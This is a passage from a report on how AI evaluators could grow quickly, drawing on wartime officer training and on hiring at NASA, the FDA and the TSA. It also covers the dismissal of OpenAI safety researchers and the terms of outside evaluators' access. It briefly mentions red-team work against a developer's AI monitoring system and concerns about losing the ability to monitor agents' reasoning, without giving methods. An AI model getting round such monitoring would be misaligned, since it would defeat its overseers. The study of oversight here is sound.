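Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. He wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual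 property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

The three then wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared that the dismissals had made their former colleagues less willing to speak freely, and urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators. They also said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

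OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

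The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. Someone could raise legitimate safety concerns and also break the rules on confidential information, and only OpenAI has the findings of its investigation. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from raising concerns, because nobody outside the investigation knows which conversations OpenAI considers acceptable. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

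This makes the terms that OpenAI set in November more important. Apollo Research can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

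Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. But an employee who wants to report a problem privately would first have to identify herself to OpenAI, and the October dismissals give her a reason not to. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would avoid this.

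### Finding people for live evaluations

METR had many other commitments when it placed six people at Anthropic. In September it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and in October and November it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It also sent someone to attack OpenAI's monitoring system and then took on the assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

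The six at Anthropic make up more than 12 per cent of METR's full-time staff. If METR sent a separate team of that size to each company that signed the White House accord, it would need 36 people, or more than 70 per cent of its staff. That would leave few people to develop new tests, manage the organisation or train newcomers. METR would probably have to assess some companies in turn, or leave them to other evaluators.

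METR has published little about how hard it finds hiring, or how it selects and trains people for live evaluations. In an online discussion before the pledges of autumn 2026, someone at METR argued that developers' willingness to share access and information limited outside evaluation more than METR's capacity or expertise did. Anthropic has since opened far more of its systems to METR, so the supply of experienced evaluators may now matter more, at least there. At OpenAI, where evaluators still have to negotiate over access, both access and the supply of evaluators are likely to be problems.

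Short placements could help train evaluators. An evaluator who spends three weeks attacking a monitoring system learns how that developer's tools work and whom to ask for help before anyone relies on her for a longer assessment. METR could send a newcomer with an experienced colleague, if the developer agreed to admit both. But a developer that approves each member of a team may prefer people it already knows, which would make it hard for newcomers to get their first placement.

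## How did armies find officers when they multiplied in size?

An army that multiplies in size can't hire trained officers from a rival, so it has to produce most of them itself. The US Army had about 190,000 soldiers in mid-1939 and nearly 8.3 million six years later. The table gives rounded figures from Defense Department statistics, which include the Army's air forces.

| 30 June | All ranks | Officers | Total compared with a year earlier |
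|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 190,000 | 14,000 | |
| 1940 | 269,000 | 18,000 | 1.4 times |
| 1941 | 1,462,000 | 100,000 | 5.4 times |
| 1942 | 3,076,000 | 206,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1943 | 6,994,000 | 580,000 | 2.3 times |
| 1944 | 7,995,000 | 777,000 | 1.1 times |
| 1945 | 8,268,000 | 892,000 | 1.0 times |

The jump in the year to June 1941 overstates the number of beginners, because the government had called up the National Guard, a part-time force that the states trained. *The Organization of Ground Combat Troops*, an official history first published in 1947, puts the Guard at about 227,000 enlisted men in July 1940, almost as many as the Regular Army (Greenfield, Palmer and Wiley, 1987). The Army also had about 104,000 reserve officers, mostly from training courses for students and other civilians. General Lesley McNair, who directed the training of the ground forces, found many of them unready.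 He said in February 1942 that the Army had not really had "the great mass of trained officers that were carried on the books".

*The Procurement and Training of Ground Combat Troops* (Palmer, Wiley and Keast, 1991; first published 1948) traces where the officers of late 1943 came from. About 300,000 had come through officer candidate schools or flying training, 180,000 from the reserve and 19,000 from the National Guard. Nearly 100,000 had received commissions straight from civilian life, almost half of them as doctors, dentists or chaplains. Only about 15,000 were regulars, or one for every 40 other officers.

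The Army kept many of its regular officers near the top. They made up 48 per cent of the officers at ground forces headquarters but less than 5 per cent of those in an average division, a fighting formation of about 15,000 people. One colonel wrote in 1943 that he and his deputy were the only regulars in their regiment. He told a friend who was about to command a new regiment to expect about 150 second lieutenants fresh from school.

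### The cadre system

To start a new division, the Army took a cadre from an existing "parent" division and built the new one around it. It had used trained groups in this way in 1940 and 1941, but McNair proposed in December 1941 that the cadre should also take special courses before the recruits arrived. The first version of his plan, from January 1942, had this timetable:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
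| Two to three months before the start | The Army chooses a cadre of 172 officers and 1,190 enlisted men, who begin preparatory training |
| At least 78 days before | The War Department names the commander and his two main deputies, who then take courses of about a month |
| 37 days before | The commander and his principal staff reach the new camp |
| About 30 days before | The rest of the cadre arrives, and 452 more officers follow, many of them straight from school |
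| First 15 days | 13,425 recruits arrive |
| 44 weeks in all | Soldiers train as individuals, then in their units, then as a whole division |

These numbers work out to about ten newcomers per cadre member, far more than the 1.35 first-year staff per longer-serving colleague in an organisation that doubles every year.

The cadre could cope partly because it had a detailed syllabus. The War Department set out what each type of unit should learn, and evening schools within the division prepared instructors, including sergeants, for the next day's lessons. Higher headquarters then tested the division at each stage. AI evaluators would find this system harder to copy because their methods are still unsettled.

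The Army changed the plan as it gained experience. By autumn 1942 the cadre had grown to 216 officers and 1,460 enlisted men, including extra clerks and mechanics. In October the Army cut the training programme to 35 weeks. McNair preferred a short programme that divisions could finish over a longer one that an urgent operation might interrupt.

The number of parent divisions limited how fast the Army could repeat this process. It had 29 infantry divisions in March 1942, according to *The Building and Training of Infantry Divisions*, an Army study. McNair planned to form 32 more divisions of all types that year, including four a month from July, Time (1942) reported. Many new divisions would therefore have to provide cadres soon after forming. In the autumn the Army began giving each new division 15 per cent more men than it needed, to cover the cadre it would later lose and other departures.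 Before that, divisions had received about 1,200 replacements about three months into training and had to fit them into a programme already under way.

Under this system, commanders were also expected to give away their best people. One regimental commander told a friend that he wanted to provide a good cadre but would not send his best officers if he could avoid it. A commander in the new 97th Division complained that about half his cadre were "castoffs". Some had come from the guardhouse, one corporal was 61, and the regiment had to teach senior sergeants how to turn left and right.

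Palmer and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a very high percentage of the men in the cadres were superior, but they worked in the headquarters that ran the system and gave no count of good and bad choices. The complaint from the 97th Division shows that a commander could use a cadre to get rid of people, but not how often commanders did this.

Existing units lost good people in other ways. They had to find candidates for officer schools, and until March 1944 their men could volunteer to train as pilots. General Ben Lear, who commanded the Second Army, complained in October 1942 that the demand for officer candidates was using up good sergeants. The quality of the candidates fell as units repeatedly searched the same ranks.

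McNair expected divisions to replace these losses themselves. When a division that had trained for almost two years asked for an experienced intelligence chief from outside, he did not accept that it needed one. He wrote that divisions had to "manufacture leaders" because higher headquarters had no troops to train them on.

Some divisions could do this better because they kept their people. John Sloan Brown's *Draftee Division* (1986) is about the 88th Infantry Division, which the Army formed in July 1942 and which fought well in Italy in 1944. Brown attributes its success partly to stable membership during training. In 1944 the Army took replacements from other divisions still in the United States, and the soldiers who joined those divisions later had to catch up quickly.

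### Officer candidate schools

George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, ordered plans for officer candidate schools in September 1940. His staff opposed the idea because the Army had plenty of reserve officers at the time. By summer 1941, the Army had called up all the available junior reserve officers, according to *A History of the Infantry School*. The schools opened that July, five months before the United States entered the war.

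The schools for the ground forces produced 1,389 officers in 1941, 54,233 in 1942 and 58,109 in 1943. By the end of 1943 their graduates made up about two-thirds of all officers in the ground arms.

Most candidates were enlisted men with at least four to six months' service. They needed a score of 110 on the Army's general aptitude test, on which 100 was meant to be average, but they didn't need a degree. A board of officers interviewed them and looked for proven leadership ability. The War Department never defined leadership ability or produced a test for it, so each board applied its own standard.

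The course lasted about three months at first and later 17 weeks. It was meant to prepare a man to lead a platoon, a unit of a few dozen soldiers. He learned to use the weapons of his branch, taught drill to his classmates, and took turns commanding them on exercises. The Army left most further training to the unit he joined.

Instructors taught the candidates and marked their tests, while separate "tactical officers" went with them to classes and exercises and judged their leadership. The candidates also ranked one another, because they lived together and saw behaviour that the tactical officers missed. A board reviewed the results at roughly the fifth, twelfth and sixteenth weeks of the longer course. It could graduate a man, make him repeat part of the course or send him back to the ranks. About a quarter of candidates did not receive a commission.

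Constant assessment made some candidates less willing to learn. They avoided asking questions or taking responsibility because a mistake might count against them. Some schools gave doubtful candidates, whom they called the "Hockey Team", extra tasks so that the tactical officers could observe them more closely. This left the other candidates with less practice and less reason to prepare.

The schools also had difficulty finding experienced people to judge candidates. Regular majors commanded candidate companies in the Infantry School's first five classes, but combat units soon needed these officers. During 1942 the schools appointed hundreds of new graduates as tactical officers, who helped decide other candidates' careers. The schools chose strong graduates and kept older officers on the final boards, but Palmer and colleagues thought these graduates had too little training for such important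 work.

The push for more officers lowered standards in 1942. The Army told commanders to use "salesmanship" to find candidates and cited a company commander who had lost his post for missing his quota. It also accepted civilian volunteers who could go home if they failed, and allowed schools to commission administrators who lacked leadership ability. At the Infantry School, the share of candidates who failed academically rose from 1.9 per cent in April to 17.3 per cent in November. The schools were screening out some of the weaker applicants, but the figures don't show how many other weak applicants graduated.

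The evidence on the graduates is favourable but mostly opinion. The colonel who advised his friend about the new regiment called officer school graduates by far the best young officers he had seen in the Army, and said he had disciplined no more than five in over four months. Ground forces headquarters also preferred them to recent graduates of the university training courses. Neither judgement was based on comparing how the two groups performed in battle.

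### A shortage, a surplus and another shortage

Selecting and training an officer for overseas service took eight to twelve months, about as long as most MATS fellowships, including extensions. By the time the extra officers were ready, the Army often needed a different number.

The worst surplus was in antiaircraft artillery. Until October 1943, the ground forces had to prepare 24,350 officers for antiaircraft combat units by the end of the year. The War Department then cut the planned size of these units, and the requirement fell to 18,845. Estimates of the surplus in December ranged from about 5,000 to more than 10,000 officers. Meanwhile, the infantry was heading for a shortage because the Army had reduced its officer training and would lose many young lieutenants after the invasion of Normandy in June 1944.

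Early graduates of the Army's antiaircraft officer school had learned a little about guns, automatic weapons and searchlights, but units complained that they had mastered none of them. From January 1943, each candidate therefore specialised in one. The new officers were more useful on arrival but harder to move when the Army no longer needed their speciality. More than 5,000 antiaircraft officers had moved to other branches by March 1944, but many needed further training. An AI organisation faces a similar trade-off if it trains newcomers to run only one kind of evaluation.

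### Temporary rank

In peacetime the Regular Army promoted officers mainly by seniority. Dwight Eisenhower spent about twelve years as a major before becoming a lieutenant colonel in 1936. During the war he received temporary promotions to colonel in March 1941, brigadier general that September and four-star general in February 1943. His permanent rank remained lieutenant colonel until August 1943.

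Temporary rank gave an officer the authority and pay of a higher post without a permanent right to it. In April 1944 Henry Miller, a major general in the air forces, talked at a London hotel about the timing of the Normandy invasion. Eisenhower sent him home as a lieutenant colonel, his permanent rank. Most wartime officers were not regulars and had no permanent rank to return to, but the Army could dismiss new officer school graduates more easily during their first six months.

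From 1943 some senior officers also had to do a job before they received the rank that went with it. The commander of a new division served for two or three months as a brigadier general before he could become a major general. After some division commanders did badly in Normandy, Marshall told the Army in July 1944 not to promote new commanders until they had succeeded in combat. AI organisations could use interim leads in the same way, if people who proved unsuited to leading could return to their old work without disgrace.

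The Army rarely used its powers to remove junior officers. In May 1943 it dismissed only four of its 500,000 officers for inefficiency, which Marshall called "inconceivable". The process was slow, and the final decision belonged to regional commanders who were not responsible for the officer's unit. The officer's own commander could more easily transfer him to another commander.

The shortage had also protected weak officers. In 1942 the Army had so many vacancies that it usually moved unsuitable officers to other posts. That December, Brigadier General John Lentz, who oversaw training at ground forces headquarters, argued for having more officers than the units needed, partly because commanders would then be more willing to remove the bad ones. A small evaluation team has the same difficulty if losing a poor tester would mean cancelling a test.

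In December 1943 the ground forces dismissed 207 officers for inefficiency, a rate of roughly 1.5 per cent a year. In January 1944 the War Department let the ground forces and their subordinate commanders decide these cases. McNair soon required commanders to report each month either how many cases they had started or that they had no unsatisfactory officers, so a commander who ignored a bad officer now had to put a false statement in writing.

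### Marshall's removal of older officers

Marshall had started removing senior officers before the United States entered the war. Many had grown old waiting for promotion in the small peacetime Army, and the National Guard had the same problem. Greenfield and colleagues report that 771 of the Guard's first lieutenants on active duty in June 1941, or 22 per cent, were over 40, and that 919 captains were over 45. Only 6,800 of the 17,752 officers serving with the Guard that September had completed a course at an Army school.

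The formal procedure for removing an officer was slow and humiliating. In May 1941 Marshall asked McNair for a way to replace unfit commanders without ruining their reputations. McNair suggested moving them to administrative posts or letting them resign with a statement that no suitable post was available. McNair first blamed commanders for the delays, saying they lacked "either the guts or the discernment to act". By September he had decided the procedure was at fault, and he obtained permission for commanders to act faster.

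A law of July 1941 also made it easier for the Army to retire regular officers, and a board of retired officers led by Marshall's predecessor, Malin Craig, chose who should go. Thomas Ricks's *The Generals* (2012) cites Marshall's estimate that he forced out at least 600 officers before the country entered the war. Of the 42 division, corps and army commanders who took part in the large 1941 training exercises, 31 soon lost their commands or moved aside for younger men, according to Christopher Gabel's history of the exercises.

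The exercises gave Marshall and McNair some evidence about each commander beyond his age. Marshall was 60 in 1941, older than many of the people he removed. McNair opposed dismissing National Guard officers all at once, because the Army might not yet have anyone better to replace them. No one can tell how the removed officers would have performed in battle, so their replacements' later success doesn't show how many of the removals were right.

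Losing a command did not always end an officer's career, so the Army could replace a commander without losing his experience altogether. Terry Allen was removed from command of the 1st Infantry Division in Sicily in August 1943, but within about two months the Army gave him the 104th Division, which he led successfully in Europe.

### Britain's New Armies

Britain had much less time. Its regular army had about 247,000 men and 12,700 regular officers in August 1914, and many of them left for France almost at once. Lord Kitchener, the war minister, asked for 100,000 volunteers on 7 August, and nearly 1.2 million men had enlisted by the end of December. He put many of them into the New Armies, which eventually had 30 divisions. Peter Simkins gives their history in *Kitchener's Army* (1988).

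Regular battalions going to France left a few officers behind to train recruits, and Kitchener kept about 500 Indian Army officers who were home on leave. He also recalled retired officers, whom younger men called "dug-outs". They knew how to run a battalion, but some had retired before the army used many of the weapons their men would face.

Most of the junior officers were young men with temporary commissions, which lasted only for the war. Many had trained in the Officers' Training Corps, which the government had set up at universities and private schools in 1908. By March 1915 about 20,600 of its past and present members had received commissions. Some 12,000 others were serving in the ranks, so the army had not made officers of all the trained men it could find. The corps taught drill and some tactics part time, and a new officer might have had little other training when he took charge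 of a platoon.

In February 1916, 18 months into the First World War, the British Army began requiring most officer candidates to spend about four months in cadet battalions, usually after serving in the ranks. Britain granted about 229,000 commissions during the war, or 18 for every regular officer it had at the start. The US Army started with a similar training system in 1941 rather than adding one partway through.

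Two New Army divisions, the 21st and 24th, had been in France for only a few weeks when they attacked at Loos in September 1915. They lost more than 8,000 men in a few hours. Their inexperience probably contributed, but they had also marched for several nights and faced barbed wire that the artillery had not cut. Both divisional commanders lost their posts within two months.

Results on the first day of the Somme, 1 July 1916, were more mixed. The 18th and 30th Divisions, both from the New Armies, took their objectives with about 3,000 casualties each. The 8th and 29th Divisions, officially regular, gained almost nothing and suffered about 5,000 each. This is the opposite of what the divisions' origins would suggest. However, French heavy artillery helped the two successful divisions, and the "regular" divisions had by then replaced many of their pre-war soldiers.

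Promotion could be extremely fast, partly because so many officers died. Roland Bradford became a second lieutenant in 1912 and a brigadier general in November 1917, when he was 25. He died in action later that month. His career shows how fast a gifted officer could rise, but he was very unusual and had joined the army before the war.

### Germany's small army of leaders

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers. Enlisted men had to serve for 12 years and officers for 25, so that Germany could not build a trained reserve by passing large numbers of civilians through the army.

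Hans von Seeckt, who led the German army until 1926, used its small size to be selective. He wanted soldiers to learn the duties of the posts above their own, so that a sergeant could lead a platoon and a junior officer could take over a larger unit. The army could then expand years later by promoting people into posts they had already trained for.

After Hitler took power in 1933, the army grew faster than even this preparation allowed. Ludwig Beck, a senior general, objected in 1934 that it was mobilising for war rather than building a peacetime force. Germany introduced conscription the next year. By autumn 1938 the active army had more than 20,000 officers, but fewer than 4,000 could have come from the officer corps of the treaty years. Some of those had been doctors or vets, and others had moved to the new air force. At most about one active officer in six therefore had that long training.

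The German army made up its shortage of officers by transferring policemen, promoting sergeants, recalling First World War veterans, absorbing Austrian officers and putting young men through shortened courses. When it mobilised about 3.7 million men in 1939, it also called up large numbers of reserve officers, which further reduced the share of officers with long peacetime training.

Historians think the German army was still uneven in quality in 1939, despite its popular reputation. Williamson Murray's *The German Response to Victory in Poland* (1981) describes senior commanders who were dissatisfied with how their troops had fought, even though they had won within weeks. Reports from the front described poor discipline and infantry who were too hesitant in attack. The army spent the following winter retraining its units, including their officers. In Murray's account, the army's main strength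 was its willingness to report its failures after a victory and correct them before attacking France.

### How the three armies compare

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | More than two years from the start of mobilisation in summer 1940 to the landings in North Africa | About one year before the first New Army divisions fought | 12 years of selective training under the treaty, then more than six years of expansion |
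| Share of experienced officers | One regular for every 40 others (end of 1943) | One pre-war regular for every 18 wartime commissions | At most one in six active officers (1938), and fewer after mobilisation |
| Speed of promotion | Eisenhower rose from lieutenant colonel to four-star general in under two years | Bradford rose from second lieutenant to brigadier general in about five | Erwin Rommel rose from captain to general in about seven |
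| Removal of failures | Many senior officers before the war, but few junior ones until late 1943 | Commanders could lose their posts quickly after a defeat | Strict selection before 1933, then looser standards as the army grew |

The American and British figures for experienced officers are not directly comparable. The American figure leaves out the reserve and National Guard. Including them would raise the share from about 2 per cent to 35 per cent, but would also count many of the people McNair found unready. The British figure compares the officers of 1914 with everyone commissioned during the war, including those who had already died or left, and it omits the part-time Territorial Force. The promotions in the table are exceptional, so they show how fast an army could promote someone rather than how fast it usually did.

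Battle results are a poor way to rank the three systems. In 1915 and 1916, British troops with too little heavy artillery attacked trenches defended by machine guns, and even the best officers could not have prevented very large losses. Germany had more tanks and aircraft than Poland, and its success in France in 1940 owed much to its plan of attack and to Allied mistakes. By the time most of the new American divisions fought, in 1944, Germany had been at war for almost five years and the Allies had far more aircraft. The three armies also expected different things of junior officers. German doctrine gave them considerable freedom in how to carry out orders, which made better use of long training.

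Preparation time and the removal of officers are easier to compare because they depend less on the enemy. Germany and the United States both trained leaders before they urgently needed them, but both had to lower their standards when they grew faster than planned. American commanders dismissed very few officers while they were short of people, even though they had the legal power to do so.

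## How did civilian agencies hire at speed, and with what results?

A civilian agency can't conscript anyone, so it has to attract recruits or persuade the government to transfer them. NASA took over whole laboratories and borrowed managers from the military. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used fees from drug companies to pay for specialists. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and the Border Patrol recruited thousands of newcomers and trained them quickly. Official records cover all four American agencies, but they contain more about failures than successes because inspectors and auditors usually arrived after something had gone wrong.

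### NASA: whole laboratories at once

NASA opened on 1 October 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. It took on the entire staff of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government research body. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) gives the size of the workforce every six months. The figures below start with a count from the committee's last day, followed by the June counts.

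| Date | Civilian employees | Compared with a year earlier | Scientists and engineers | Military officers on loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1958 | 7,966 | | 2,648 | 74 |
| June 1959 | 9,235 | | 3,194 | 58 |
| June 1960 | 10,232 | 1.11 times | 3,509 | 52 |
| June 1961 | 17,471 | 1.71 times | 5,765 | 88 |
| June 1962 | 23,686 | 1.36 times | 8,161 | 138 |
| June 1963 | 29,934 | 1.26 times | 10,978 | 216 |
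| June 1964 | 32,499 | 1.09 times | 12,427 | 250 |
| June 1965 | 34,049 | 1.05 times | 13,265 | 222 |
| June 1966 | 35,708 | 1.05 times | 14,060 | 305 |
| June 1967 | 35,860 | 1.00 times | 14,455 | 309 |

NASA's fastest growth came from a transfer on 10 July 1960, when the Army handed over 4,256 people, including Wernher von Braun's rocket team. These people became the staff of the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama and made up almost three-fifths of NASA's growth in the year to June 1961. Van Nimmen and colleagues note that most such transfers were purely administrative, so people kept their desks, their equipment and usually their supervisors. NASA had also taken about 200 people from a Navy satellite project and acquired the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whose staff remained employees of the California Institute of Technology.

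NASA's ordinary hiring sped up after President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 to land an American on the moon within the decade. In the year to June 1962, it hired about 7,000 permanent staff and lost about 2,200, or 13 per cent of the permanent staff it had at the start of the year. The next year it hired about 8,700 and lost about 3,200, or 15 per cent. On those figures, it had about one first-year employee for every two longer-serving ones, a far lower proportion than in an organisation that doubles in size every year.

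Some parts of the agency grew much faster than this. The Manned Spacecraft Center, which managed the Apollo spacecraft, went from 794 employees in June 1961 to 1,786 a year later and 3,345 the year after that. At most 24 per cent of its staff in June 1963 could have been there two years earlier. But it had started with a core staff from the Space Task Group, about 490 people whom NASA had separated from its Langley laboratory in 1959. Langley grew by only about a quarter between 1961 and 1963.

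Between September 1958 and June 1967, the number of NASA staff in the senior civil service grades GS-14 to GS-18 grew tenfold, from 542 to 5,516, while the agency's total workforce grew four and a half times. Congress also let NASA fill a few hundred of its top posts outside the normal civil service rules, as Britain and the United States now do for some AI evaluators.

NASA's own staff did only a small part of the work. In 1965 it had 34,300 employees, while its contractors had 376,700 people working on its programmes, or 11 for each employee. NASA's predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, had done most of its research itself, and the shift to contractors overloaded NASA's administrators. The number of professional administrators, such as contracting and finance specialists, grew nearly sixfold, from 792 in December 1960 to 4,644 in June 1967, while the whole workforce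 roughly doubled.

### Borrowed managers and the Apollo 1 fire

George Mueller ran NASA's manned space flight office from 1963 to 1969, according to the NASA monograph *Managing the Moon Program*. He came from Space Technology Laboratories, which had helped the Air Force develop missiles. Early in 1964 Brigadier General Samuel Phillips, who had run the Minuteman nuclear missile programme, joined him as deputy director of Apollo. Air Force/Space Digest (1964) presented the appointment as proof of how much NASA owed to Air Force management, though a magazine about the Air Force could be expected to take that view.

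Phillips became director of Apollo later that year. He thought NASA was technically excellent but had almost no experience of managing large programmes, and he asked the Air Force for officers to fill 55 management posts. Military officers on loan never reached 1 per cent of NASA's civilian headcount, but they mattered because of the posts they held.

They brought a method called programme management. NASA's first administrator had already borrowed it from the military and its contractors in the late 1950s, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, and the agency expanded it for Apollo. One office at headquarters set the schedule, budget and specifications for the whole programme, and matching offices at each centre reported to it. Engineers had to document each change to a critical system and tell everyone whose work it might affect. NASA needed a system like this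 because its laboratories came from different organisations and had their own ways of working.

On 27 January 1967 a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed three astronauts during a ground test. NASA's Apollo 204 Review Board reported in April that nobody responsible for the test had recognised it as hazardous. The spacecraft had arrived from its manufacturer, North American Aviation, with 113 significant engineering orders outstanding, and NASA's records of the design omitted 22 recent orders. The board blamed some slow responses to changing requirements on programme management problems and on poor relations among NASA's centres and with the contractor.

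Programme management should have prevented these faults. Phillips had found serious problems at North American more than a year before the fire. In December 1965 he told the company that he could see no sound basis for confidence in its future performance. His team also concluded that the division building the spacecraft had too many people and would do better work with fewer. The Senate space committee later judged that these problems had not led to the fire, but said that NASA should have told the committee about them.

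The fire is hard to blame on inexperienced new staff. NASA's headcount had grown by about 5 per cent a year since mid-1964, so most staff had been there for several years, and the board did not report a shortage of experienced people. But most of the board's members worked for NASA, so they had less reason than outsiders to question how the agency had grown. Congress responded to the fire by creating a permanent safety panel to advise NASA. Phillips remained in charge of Apollo until after the first moon landing in July 1969. The landing is good evidence that the agency's management could do the job, but not that it was safe throughout.

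### The FDA: company fees and more reviewers

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. In the 1980s and early 1990s, patients' groups and drug companies complained that its reviews took too long. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay a fee with each application, and the agency used the money to hire reviewers and promised to meet deadlines.

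The FDA planned to add about 600 staff in the first five years. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that posts for reviewing new drugs had risen by 77 per cent, from about 1,300 to about 2,300. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that the FDA's main drug centre employed 1,041 people in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005.

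Growth of 77 per cent over about nine years is less than 7 per cent a year, so the FDA could train new reviewers alongside many experienced ones. The recruits were mostly doctors, chemists, pharmacologists and statisticians, who already had a profession and had to learn to apply it to a company's evidence.

The average FDA drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to Wall Street Journal figures in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The GAO found that the median for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The extra staff and the deadlines were introduced together, so these figures don't show how much each contributed to the faster reviews.

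The work was also hard on reviewers. The GAO found that attrition in most of the FDA's scientific occupations was higher than at comparable health agencies. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, 58 per cent of reviewers said six months was too short for an urgent review. Forty per cent of those with at least five years at the agency thought the process left less room for thorough scientific work than it once had. These staff were best placed to make the comparison, although long-serving employees often remember the past fondly.

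### Approvals just before the deadline

The user-fee agreements gave the FDA 12 months to decide on most drugs, reduced to 10 months after 1997, and six months for "priority" drugs that offered an important advance. The agency had to meet these deadlines in 90 per cent of cases or risk losing the fees that paid its reviewers. Once a review was late, finishing it quickly no longer helped the agency reach 90 per cent.

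Carpenter and colleagues tested whether this affected the timing of approvals. Using 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992.

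The change in the deadline for standard drugs is even better evidence. Under the first agreement, approvals bunched in the twelfth month, and after 1997 they became much more common in the tenth. A cause other than the deadline might explain one peak, but it is unlikely to explain why the peak moved when the deadline did. The later peak was less sharp, since the drop in the eleventh and twelfth months was not statistically significant.

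The more serious claim is that drugs approved near a deadline were less safe. Carpenter and two co-authors reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008 that 14 per cent of these drugs later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. A problem counted as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest the FDA puts on a label.

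The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the drug centre, also argued that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before their deadlines, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, few other drugs would be left to compare them with.

Carpenter admitted in July 2008 that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gave his corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others. The gap was slightly narrower than in his original figures but still large.

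Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If the 88 drugs had been as safe as the others, about four of them would have had a severe problem. The finding therefore depends on roughly nine drugs, and reclassifying a few cases could change it considerably. On these figures, only 28 per cent of approvals came near a deadline, far from Throckmorton's "vast majority". The two sides may have counted differently when the FDA sent an application back and a new review period began.

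The 2012 study looked at 337 drugs that companies had submitted since 1993, and allowed for the disease, the year, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. It compared approvals in the last two months before a deadline with all other approvals:

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| New black box warning | 3.27 times as high | Yes |
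| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times as high | Yes |
| Withdrawal of some forms or doses | 1.54 times as high | No |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 5 per cent of ordinary drugs received a new black box warning, odds 3.27 times as high would mean a rate of about 15 per cent.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that deadlines interfered with the last stage of a review, when the agency decides what warnings to put on the label and how to manage known risks. A hurried reviewer might correctly approve a drug but fail to tell doctors enough about who should avoid it. This would explain a rise in later warnings better than a rise in withdrawals.

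The fullest reply was *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had also answered the 2008 study. They argued that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis ignored obvious differences between drugs. After they corrected the data and added other plausible explanations, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Because there were so few withdrawals to study, this result leaves the size of the effect very uncertain and does not prove that deadlines were harmless.

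Other research suggests the problem extends beyond the user-fee law. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times later had more reports of serious side effects. No law set these deadlines, so officials were probably trying to finish pending work. However, drug companies may also rush to finish applications by the end of the year, and rushed applications could be worse to begin with.

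Even if deadlines caused some harm, faster approval may have saved more lives by getting useful drugs to patients sooner. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times* notes that there was little evidence on whether the FDA was too fast or too slow, because the harms and benefits of speed are both hard to measure. The GAO found that 3.5 per cent of the new drugs approved between 1993 and 2000 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, little more than the 3.1 per cent of those approved between 1985 and 1992. For drugs approved from 1997 to 2000, the rate was 5.3 per cent. These comparisons involve small numbers, and the types of drug had changed.

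This evidence does not show that newly hired reviewers made worse decisions. Carpenter's team measured when the FDA approved each drug, but not how long its reviewer had worked there. Researchers have been able to measure length of service for patent examiners. An agency that hired only experienced reviewers could still rush if its income depended on meeting a deadline.

### The TSA: 50,000 screeners in a year

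After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave the government one year to replace the private companies that screened airline passengers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had 13 employees in January 2002. It met the deadline that November, and by spring 2003 it had about 55,600 passenger and baggage screeners. This was more than it could afford, so it set out to cut 6,000 of them by September 2003. The wartime Army had similarly trained more antiaircraft officers than it could use.

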